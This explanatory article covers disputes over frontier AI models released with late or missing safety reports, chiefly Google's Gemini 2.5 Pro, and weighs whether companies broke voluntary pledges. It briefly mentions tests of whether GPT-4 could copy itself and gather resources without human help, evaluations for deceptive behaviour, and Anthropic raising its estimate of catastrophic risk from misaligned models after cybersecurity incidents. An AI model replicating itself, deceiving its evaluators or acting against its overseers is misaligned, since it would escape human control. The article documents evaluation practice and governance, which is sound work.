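# Criticism of frontier AI models released without safety reports, 2024–2026

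## What a safety report is and what companies had promised to publish

A safety report is a developer's published account of how it tested an AI model for dangers and what it found. Most developers call theirs a system card or a model card, and they use the two names loosely. The reports discussed here cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced ones, though companies and lawmakers draw that boundary in different places. Between 2024 and 2026, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each released a leading model whose safety report was late, thin or missing, and researchers, journalists, campaigners and legislators objected. Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the critics relied mainly on promises the companies had made to governments in 2023 and 2024.

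### What a report contains

The oldest part of a safety report is a statement of intended use, which covers what the developer built the model to do, for whom, and which uses fall outside its scope. The report also includes ordinary test results, such as scores in coding or mathematics. These parts have caused little dispute compared with the parts about danger, since a company selling a model has its own reasons to publish what the model does well.

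A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers compare the results with thresholds in a safety framework, the company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a typical example, with two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that its model had reached the lower level but not the higher one, acknowledged some uncertainty about this, and released Fable 5.1 with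 the biological safeguards it had already used on Fable 5. Outsiders can dispute each of these steps only because Anthropic published them.

Red-teaming means hiring or inviting people to attack a model and make it misbehave. For GPT-4, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, and gave them early versions of the model with few safeguards. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes their work and notes that most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced the risks they looked for. Some developers also have outside organisations run tests. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, did a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.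 In 2026, METR did comparable work for Anthropic on whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research.

The last part covers safeguards, which are measures meant to keep users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, running filters that block certain exchanges, and limiting who gets access. Anthropic gave only vetted individuals and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, while the general public got Fable 5.1, whose filters block some work in biology and cybersecurity.

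Readers trust a safety report mostly when it includes findings the company would rather not have made. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Readers also use the reports to challenge companies, which they could not do in such detail without a published report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews each major card at length, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

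Safety reports differ a good deal between companies in what they cover. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents and found that xAI's Grok 4.1 report concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk. OpenAI's GPT-5 report had the most extensive safety evaluations, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 report described the whole system in the most detail. Across 100 model cards, technical topics appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical topics often appeared less than half the time. These percentages measure only whether a topic appears at all, so they probably make the weaker cards look better than they are.

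### Where the form came from

The model card began as a record of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released machine-learning model should come with one. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The proposal was a response to discrimination. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and the errors had come to light only after companies had put the systems to use. The proposed card therefore had sections for intended use, for the data behind the tests, and above all for results broken down by group, such as age, race and sex, alone and in combination. The paper did not discuss weapons, and its two worked examples were detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments.

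Mitchell and colleagues wanted the card to accompany the model so that people could consult it before using the model, and critics of late reports rely on this point. The proposal also let developers tailor the sections and withhold private information or proprietary training techniques, which companies can cite to defend short reports.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, turned the model card into a report on danger. OpenAI credited two inspirations, the model card and the "system card", a name Meta had used in 2022 for documents that covered a whole system rather than only the model inside it. The GPT-4 card ran to dozens of pages and covered weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and privacy as well as the older concern with bias. It compared an early version of the model that had minimal safeguards to the released version, so that readers could see what the safeguards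 achieved. OpenAI called the card incomplete and left out image capabilities. It tested the launch version internally on 10 March and released the model and the card together on 14 March, which showed that a company could finish testing and publish within days.

### Why the developer writes it

Testing a model through its public interface once it is on sale is a poor substitute for a safety report. The public cannot try the version without safeguards, or learn which tests the company ran before release and what it did about bad results.

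*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out what outside evaluators would need from a company. The minimum includes the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), a list of the safeguards in place, and some account of internal test runs, including conflicting results. A thorough check would require the full internal reports with their methods and thresholds, the red-teaming transcripts, and direct access to the filters that run alongside the model. Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some of this, since detailed transcripts might teach someone something dangerous. The paper proposes redacting sensitive details that are not essential to the result and restricting who sees the riskiest reports.

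The company that profits from releasing a model is usually also the only one able to write the report on its dangers. Mitchell and colleagues proposed naming the developer on a model card partly so that readers could infer possible conflicts of interest. Outside testers reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they depend on the access the company grants.

### Three voluntary pledges

Critics in 2025 appealed to three documents. The first was the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading companies that July. The second was the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued in October 2023. The third was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), which companies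 made at a summit in South Korea on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the wording.

| Pledge | Who signed | Models it covers | What signatories should publish | Deadline or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic; eight more in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | Generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier (July wording) or than the company's own best model (September wording) | Reports on all new significant public releases, with safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and results of adversarial testing | No deadline, no penalty |
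| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | No common signing ceremony; organisations may endorse it, and Google was among those that committed to it | The most advanced AI systems, including foundation models and generative systems | Transparency reports on all new significant releases, with evaluations, limitations, risks and red-teaming results | No deadline, no penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI; others by February 2025 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses; also a safety framework | Framework due by the AI summit in France in early 2025; no deadline for reports on models, no penalty |

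The White House text is the most specific about what a report should contain. Under its sixth commitment, reports should include the results of dangerous-capability tests, except findings that would be irresponsible to disclose. The Seoul text repeats the heading of that commitment almost word for word in a list of current best practices, but omits the sentence describing what a report should include. It adds broader promises of openness about risk assessment, with an exception for sensitive information. The difference matters most for xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments but took part in none of the three White House rounds.

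Between July and September, the White House changed its wording on which models the reporting commitment covered. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, traces the change to the announcement of the second group of signatories. If a company releases a model that is better than any it has made before but still behind a rival's, it owes a report under the September wording but not under the July wording.

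All three texts call for safety work before a model is released, but none sets a deadline for publishing a report on it. The White House document obliges companies to make sure products are safe before releasing them to the public, the Hiroshima code calls for testing in particular before deployment, and the Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment. A company could therefore test a model, release it, publish a report months later, and still claim to have kept its commitments.

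The purpose of the pledges gives critics a good answer. The White House signatories acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and a report that arrives after millions of people have started using a model does little to help them do so. Under the Hiroshima code, reports are likewise meant to help users interpret a system's output. However, I find nothing in the wording of the pledges that sets a deadline for publication.

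*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) says that Google, when asked about the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, called it "forthcoming". That answer is hard to refute without a publication deadline.

The lack of penalties was deliberate. The White House presented its commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Voluntary pledges were useful in the meantime because governments could obtain them in weeks and companies could try out different ways of meeting them. But Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it. Soon after the announcement, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien also observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not explain how the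 results of red-teaming should affect the decision to release a model.

The G7 went a little further and promised to develop monitoring tools. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, later offered a questionnaire that takes an organisation three to four hours to complete. One of its seven sections covers transparency reporting. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) drew on answers from 20 organisations. Answering is also voluntary, and a questionnaire about a company's general practice does not replace a report on a particular model.

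At Seoul, some supporters expected public pressure to enforce the commitments. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that the commitments would help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. In the same announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but thought regulation would have to accompany them. Later events supported both views. The pledges gave critics a standard for judging companies, but critics soon found they could do little with it except complain.

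### Practice by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues provide the best record of what companies were publishing before the disputes of 2025. They divided the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had made public by 31 December 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%; the average was a little over 50%. Seven indicators concerned public reporting. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which the researchers attributed to market incentives, and every company except Apple reported inappropriate uses. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven, on limitations and appropriate uses.

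By the end of 2024, it was therefore normal for companies to publish something about their flagship models. None of the study's seven indicators measured whether they did so on the day of release, so a high score is evidence that a company regularly disclosed information, but not that it did so promptly.

Companies were slower to keep their promises of early access for government testers. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give UK researchers early access to new models, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, companies agreed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute (since February 2025 the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) test models before deployment. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four major developers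 had yet to provide that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given this record, a spokesperson said the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves.

Access improved later in the year. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums giving the UK institute's American counterpart access to their new models before and after release (*OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*, Communications of the ACM). Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that by November the UK institute had tested 16 models in a year, one of them from OpenAI. The institute can also test models already on the market, so that total does not show whether the companies had kept their Bletchley promises. It still had no statutory powers, so it relied on companies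 to volunteer their models.

### The disputed releases

The main cases, in order of date, are these:

- February 2025: OpenAI released deep research, a tool that carries out long research tasks online, and published its system card weeks later.
- March 2025: Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it presented as its most capable model yet, without a model card.
- April 2025: Meta released Llama 4 with a safety report that critics found short and lacking in detail.
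- April 2025: OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
- July 2025: xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report.
- August 2025: Sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, in an open letter covered by Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*.
- 2026: OpenAI's new releases drew complaints under SB 53, and the argument moved from promises to law.

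## When a model counts as released: Gemini 2.5 Pro

The pledges' duties apply when a model is released or deployed, and in the spring of 2025 Google put the meaning of both words in dispute. Deployment means putting a model into use, and this section concerns use by people outside the company. Use by a developer's own staff raises separate problems. On 25 March Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, called the release "experimental", and published no safety report for 22 days. Whether the report was late depends on whether an experimental release counts as a release under the pledges.

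### From launch to technical report

Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, announced the model in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). He described it as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks and said it ranked first by a wide margin on LMArena, a leaderboard that measures human preferences. Developers could use it immediately in Google AI Studio, a site for trying the company's models, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Pricing for "scaled production use" would follow within weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not mention safety. Within days, the AI newsletter Transformer noted the omission in *Google breaks its promises* and called the launch one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

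On 29 March Google extended the experimental model to all Gemini app users, including those who paid nothing. In its announcement, Google said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap" (Android Authority, 2025). TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

In the following week, Google gave two explanations for the missing report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming"; it had still not appeared when Nolan and Kahn published their article on 9 April. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental. Google also began selling access to the model before it published a card. In *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, it announced a paid "public preview" with higher usage limits and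 kept the experimental version available for free.

Google published the first model card on 16 April. Fortune reported that it was six pages long, and TIME reported eight. An archived copy of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages, which matches TIME's count. Leaving out the cover and the last page, which holds only the end of a list of safeguards, gives Fortune's count of six.

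On 28 April, 34 days after the launch, Google replaced this with a fuller version, which TIME describes as 17 pages long, with results from specific dangerous-capability evaluations. Google revised the card again on 9 May, and that version has 17 numbered pages plus a cover. The technical report on the whole model family, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June, about three months after the public first used the model.

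### The argument for waiting

According to TIME, Doshi said that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects user feedback, and improves the model before a production launch. She said Google had already run safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and would publish a model card describing them when the production version came out. By this reasoning, an experimental release is a stage of development, the earlier tests protect its users, and the card documents the finished product.

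Google had described the experimental category before Doshi referred to it. In *Experimental models*, a page of developer documentation from early 2025, the company said it released such models to gather feedback and to get updates to developers quickly. It also said that the models were not for production use and that it could swap one for another without notice. This kind of feedback is valuable because large numbers of users try things that a company's own testers don't think of.

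The claim that the release was limited is much harder to defend. According to the same page, Google made its experimental models available to all users of its API, and by the time Doshi spoke it had also given Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone with the app. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, Google's Logan Kilpatrick called it the first experimental model with higher usage limits and billing. Usage limits restrict how much each person can use a model without restricting who has access.

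Google could also have gathered feedback from a smaller group. Another post titled *Gemini 2.5*, from May 2025, said Google would give Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning problems, to "trusted testers" before making it widely available. An experiment on that scale fits Doshi's description far better than the 25 March launch does.

The best reason to delay the report until the production version is that the model was still changing. Google released another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and an upgraded preview in June, which it said would become the stable version within a couple of weeks. A long report on the March version would have been partly out of date by summer, and customers choosing a model to build on mostly care about the version that will last.

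But the people who used the model in March used the March version, and a report on the June version would have described a different one. A more serious problem is that an experimental model may never reach production. Google warned developers of this in its documentation, and it had already happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its list of published cards, Google released that model "as an experimental model only", and the list has no card for it. Under Doshi's rule, a company can offer a leading model to the public, withdraw it months later, and never have to publish a report.

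Google did not keep to the rule for long, even with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published the April card about two months before the production version, and explained in the May revision that it had renamed the "Preview" model "Experimental (03-25)". The April card therefore covered the experimental model, which shows that Google could write a report on a model at that stage.

Google's later practice supports the same conclusion. It published model cards for Gemini 3 Pro (dated November 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (dated February 2026), although neither model had a stable version by July 2026. By then Google had shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview and still labelled Gemini 3.1 Pro a preview. It was also telling developers that they could use preview models for production.

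### What the critics put in its place

Critics consider a model deployed once anyone can use it, whatever the company calls it. For this reason, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the campaign group PauseAI, dates the start of public availability to 25 March. Nolan reports that the parliamentarians who later wrote to Google asked it to adopt the same definition.

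The premise is persuasive because the dangers a safety report covers depend on access to the model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack gets the same help from a model labelled "experimental" as from the identical model labelled "stable". A label can reasonably warn users that the model makes mistakes or may be withdrawn next month, which matters to a business deciding whether to rely on it. But it doesn't protect third parties whom a user might harm, since they never agreed to take part in the experiment.

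If every public test required a full report, companies might test less in public or save their changes for a few large releases, and either would give outsiders less warning of what is coming. But this is mostly an argument against requiring long reports for minor models. Google had announced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and the leader on common benchmarks, so it is difficult to think of a release with a stronger case for a report.

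### Previews, developer access, staged launches and updates

OpenAI's practice with GPT-4.5 suggests that a company can release a paid research preview without delaying its safety report. OpenAI (2025) described the model as a "research preview" and dated its system card 27 February 2025, when it was releasing the model. Charging for access does little for safety, although a delay may seem more reasonable when fewer people can use the model. A company doesn't learn what users intend by charging them, as it can by vetting them, which Anthropic later required for Mythos 5.1.

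Some models reach outsiders only through an API, the programming interface that developers use to build a model into their own products. If any developer can sign up, the company has a weak case for saying that it has not released the model to the public, even though ordinary people may never see the model's name. The developer's customers use the model indirectly, and the developer has to decide which uses are safe, a decision the original model card was meant to help with. "Public deployment" would be a strained description of an API open only to a few partners whom the company has chosen.

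A staged rollout is the most difficult case, and OpenAI's research tool, deep research, is the clearest example. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to Pro, its top plan for individuals, with a limit of 100 queries a month. A day later, OpenAI said in a note added to *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it had tested the underlying model before launch, had rated it "medium" risk, and would publish a system card when it widened access to Plus, a cheaper plan. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, the same day that all Plus users got access, according to an update to the launch post. TIME gives the delay as 22 days, but 25 February was 23 days after the launch.

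OpenAI had a better case for waiting than Google did. It had actually restricted access in the first stage, named the event that would trigger the report, and given the overall risk rating almost immediately. OpenAI also said that the tests had exposed ways to improve its methods, and that it did more human and automated testing for certain risks before broadening access.

The weak point is that the first stage was open to anyone who would pay. Deep research was the first model that OpenAI had rated medium risk for cybersecurity, and its rules at the time barred it from deploying a model rated any higher. Pro subscribers therefore used a model at the highest risk level allowed for three weeks before they could read why OpenAI had rated it that way. OpenAI could have published what it knew on 2 February and added the later tests when it had them. Its note of 3 February shows that even a paragraph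 is useful. A short statement on launch day, with a full report to follow, would address much of the complaint about staged releases.

With updates, the worry is instead that a strict rule would demand too much. The May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (05-06) was better than the March version at some coding tasks and slightly worse on several other tests. Google revised the card by 9 May but did not repeat every evaluation. It reran some of the cybersecurity tests, on which the two versions did about equally well, and checked the new version for child safety. For biological weapons, automated AI research and deceptive behaviour, it relied on the March results. Google reasoned that the earlier model had stayed far enough below the danger levels for a modest update to be safe.

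This seems a sensible way to treat a small change, and Google told readers which results it had carried over. But many small changes could add up, or a company could call a large change small. In April, a Google spokesperson had said the company would publish its more complete report only "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, worried that this might leave out fine-tuned versions, which are models trained further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. He said these versions can behave very differently from the model they came from (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

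### Late reports and late tests

Critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro made two separate complaints. The first was that Google published its safety report late, which the dates alone prove. The second was that the late report suggested late testing, so Google might have released the model before it knew how dangerous it was. This complaint needs a different kind of evidence. It is also more serious, because a test can only influence the decision to release a model if the company has the result before it decides.

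Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market quickly and look into its safety later. Her comparison fits a company that skipped its tests. Finishing the tests but publishing late is less alarming, though outsiders cannot easily tell which a company has done.

OpenAI reported its safety testing of GPT-4o months after releasing the model. McKay, in *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*, places the public release in May 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August. This delay was about four times as long as Google's, and OpenAI had not called the model experimental. OpenAI wrote that it evaluates new models thoroughly before deploying them. However, Stein-Perlman (2024), who welcomed the card with the words "At last" in *GPT-4o System Card*, a post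 on the forum LessWrong, noted that METR and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had done their evaluations after deployment.

| Model | How the company offered it | Release | First safety report | Delay | Timing of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General release, with some features held back | May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | About three months | OpenAI's own tests before release; METR and Apollo after |
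| Deep research | Pro subscribers first | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Main tests before release; more before wider access |
| GPT-4.5 | "Research preview" | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | None | Before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Experimental", then also a paid preview | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | General safety tests before release; dangerous-capability tests unclear |

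When the April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared without important results, Bankston offered two explanations. The omission suggested to him that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the launch and perhaps still hadn't. Kahn and Nolan report that he thought Google might instead have finished testing and adopted a policy of withholding results until the full release. A slow internal review would also explain the gap, although Google revised the card within days of the May version.

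The evidence from Google's documents is mixed. In its statement of 2 April, the company mentioned development evaluations, which its engineers use while building a model, and assurance evaluations, which a separate team inside Google runs to inform the release decision. It did not mention dangerous-capability tests. In the April card, Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release", including tests under its safety framework. This is the best evidence in Google's favour, but the card was for the Preview, so "release" might refer to the paid launch in April rather than to 25 March.

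The May revision no longer had the words "prior to release" in that passage. Google had rewritten several sentences around them, so the deletion may mean nothing. The revision also had a new, more revealing section on dangerous capabilities, in which Google explained that it sets alert thresholds well below the levels at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm. If one model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay under the danger level. Google wrote that, on this basis, the results for Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would probably stay below the danger levels.

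Google would have had little need for that reasoning if it had finished the same tests on Gemini 2.5 before the launch. By the same reasoning, Google could release the model first, test it for dangerous capabilities afterwards, and still follow its own framework. However, the framework calls for extra tests after an exceptional jump in capability, and Kavukcuoglu had announced "a big leap over 2.0" in coding. Google made its own judgement about whether that jump was exceptional under the framework.

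In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below every danger level but crossed one alert threshold, for help with serious cyberattacks. Google concluded that a later version might reach the danger level within months, and said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The published record does not show whether Google had this result before it released the model on 25 March and failed to tell the public, or failed to finish the testing before release. The passage about Gemini 2.0 makes late testing somewhat more likely, at least for some of the dangerous-capability tests, but Bankston's suspicion remains unproven.

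The newsletter Transformer argued that the uncertainty was itself the harm. It reasoned that when companies regulate themselves, transparency is the only way to enforce good practice, and that without a card nobody outside Google could know whether the company had done any safety evaluations. Requiring companies to publish on the day of release would remove much of this uncertainty, because they cannot publish results they do not have. Even in a late report, it would help to include the dates of the tests. OpenAI dated an internal test in its GPT-4 report, but Google gave no dates for its dangerous-capability tests in either the April card or the May revision.

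## Whether Google broke a promise: the letter from UK parliamentarians

On 29 August 2025, five months after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. The parliamentarians who signed it accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Whether Google broke a promise or only published late depends on what it had promised, and the Seoul text is loose enough that people who agree on the facts can still disagree about that.

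### The campaign and its demands

PauseAI wants a moratorium on frontier AI development until developers can ensure that advanced systems are safe, but it asked Google for much less. On 30 June 2025 it held a protest, which it called its biggest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office. In *The Google DeepMind Protest*, the group accepted that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argued that if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were fairly low, nobody would be able to hold them to account once the risks were high.

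The protesters made three demands, which PauseAI UK repeated word for word in the letter two months later:

- Google should define "deployment" so that any publicly accessible model counts as deployed.
- It should publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
- It should state, for each model, which government agencies and independent organisations are involved in testing, and exactly when they test.

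PauseAI volunteers emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. TIME and Nolan both reported 60 signatories, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. Fourteen were MPs, the only signatories with a vote in the House of Commons, where any law on the subject would have to pass. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, including the bishops of Oxford and Leeds. The other 27 belonged to the devolved legislatures, with ten each from Scotland and Northern Ireland and seven from Wales. The signatories came from more than ten parties and included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

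The signatories said Google had made three promises: to test models before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate"; to be publicly transparent about testing; and to disclose how outsiders such as governments are involved. These roughly correspond to paragraphs I, VII and VIII of the Seoul commitments.

### Paragraph I: assessing risks before deployment

In paragraph I of AGORA's copy, the companies commit to assessing the risks of their frontier models at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system". They also "should" consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent testers or their home governments.

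The commitment firmly requires companies to assess risks, but it leaves much about the use of outside evaluators to their judgement. The letter describes the duty to assess risks as "conducting safety tests", which is somewhat stricter than the original wording, because a company can still assess a new model's risks, though perhaps poorly, by reasoning partly from tests of an older one, as Google did with its results for Gemini 2.0.

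Google said in April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and nobody has shown this to be false, so its critics cannot prove that it broke the letter of paragraph I. In its briefing, PauseAI accused Google only of violating the paragraph's spirit, because the first safety report came almost a month after the launch and did not mention external testing. Even this argument is odd, since paragraph I does not concern publication, and a company could comply by assessing its model thoroughly and telling nobody.

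In April, Google had not answered Fortune's questions about whether UK AISI was involved in the testing. Better evidence emerged on the day PauseAI UK published the letter, when a Google spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the institute and with a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. However, Google said that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to release the model to the public.

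This does not settle whether Google complied with paragraph I, because the Seoul text contains no promise of any particular evaluator access. The text also defines a company's home government as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. The signatory is Google, which is based in California, so its home government is the US government, even though DeepMind is in London. UK AISI could still count as an independent evaluator, but paragraph I mentions such evaluators only as examples.

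The complaint about UK AISI fits two older promises of early access, from June 2023 and from the Bletchley summit, better than it fits the Seoul commitments. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was deployed on 25 March, Google's admission is hard to reconcile with those promises. The signatories cited neither, perhaps because the Seoul commitments are a single text with numbered paragraphs and a list of companies that agreed to it.

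If outside evaluation is meant to catch dangers that a company has missed, it is most valuable before the public can use the model, though Google could answer that UK AISI's tests could still have improved later versions.

Some of the letter's supporters inferred that if UK AISI had to wait, the other outside testers probably did too. That is plausible but unproven, because Google gave TIME no dates for Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis, and a company may find it easier to arrange early access for a contractor than for a government.

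### Paragraph VII: public transparency

Paragraph VII calls for "public transparency on the implementation of the above", meaning paragraphs I to VI. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share the more detailed information with trusted bodies such as its home government, "as appropriate". The parliamentarians' letter cited the promise of transparency without mentioning these exceptions.

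The agreement does not make clear whether a company has to be transparent about each model or only about its general approach, but the first reading is better. Paragraph I is among the paragraphs a company has to be transparent about, and companies carry it out by assessing particular models. A general policy cannot show that Google did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could argue that it had explained its approach in its safety framework, and the UK government gave some support to the second reading in May 2024, when it announced that the agreement committed companies to "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety". Even if the agreement requires transparency about each model, it sets no deadline.

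The exceptions do little to justify Google's delay. They allow a company to withhold sensitive information, but Google published its general safety results in April and its dangerous-capability results soon afterwards, so it would be difficult to explain why those results were too sensitive to publish in March. The exceptions are a better defence for what Google never published, such as the details of its tests for biological weapons, which might help someone build one.

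In the opening section of the commitments, the companies say that their approaches may change and promise to disclose any change, and their reasons for it, "through public updates". Google could also have announced before the launch, then, that it would no longer publish reports on experimental models. Instead, Tulsee Doshi gave that explanation to a reporter nine days after the launch.

Google can therefore argue that it complied with the wording of paragraph VII, because it published a report and had no deadline. Its conduct is much harder to reconcile with the paragraph's spirit, since for 22 days users had only Google's assurance that it had tested the model.

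### Paragraph VIII: explaining who else took part

Critics have their best case under paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" and academics are involved in assessing the risks of their models. Under the words "if at all", a company may do without outsiders, but it would have to say so. Paragraph VIII also has no "as appropriate" and no exception for commercial secrets.

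PauseAI traced what Google disclosed about outside testers. On 9 April, Fortune reported that Google had not answered its questions about UK AISI. The 16 April model card did not mention external testing. The 28 April version referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them. Later technical reports did not name them either, or state whether any government had been involved. Google first named testers 157 days after the launch, in response to TIME. PauseAI concluded that Google had "explicitly violated" the commitment.

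Google has a possible defence, because Paragraph VIII refers to the process of assessing "AI models and systems" in general. A company might therefore satisfy it with one standing explanation instead of a new one for each model. Google had given a general explanation of this kind in a report for the OECD, where it wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" when it needs their expertise to help judge how close a model is to a danger level. That wording leaves unclear whether Google does use outside evaluators, and whether they include governments.

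PauseAI weakened its case slightly by stressing that Google had refused to answer reporters. The Seoul commitments do not require companies to answer the press, so a company that had already explained its arrangements in a public document could decline to comment without breaking its promise. Google's refusal mattered because its documents on the model did not answer the question either.

Google probably broke paragraph VIII as written between March and August 2025. Its reply to TIME made up for much of this by naming UK AISI and three other testers and revealing roughly when the institute had received the model. But the reply was only an emailed statement to a magazine, and the word "including" left open whether there were other testers.

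### The pledge to "publicly report"

The press coverage emphasised a different phrase. TIME and Nolan both wrote that signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. This pledge belongs to the list of best practices, outside the numbered paragraphs, and the parliamentarians did not quote it. It does not mention risk assessments. (Both articles also dated the summit to February 2024, when it took place in May.)

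Google reported the model's capabilities on the first day and the rest later. Since the pledge sets no deadline, it would be hard to argue that Google broke it as written. Google might have kept the pledge even if its model card had left out every test for dangerous capabilities, so critics who relied on this phrase were using one of the weaker parts of the text.

### How much a promise without a date requires

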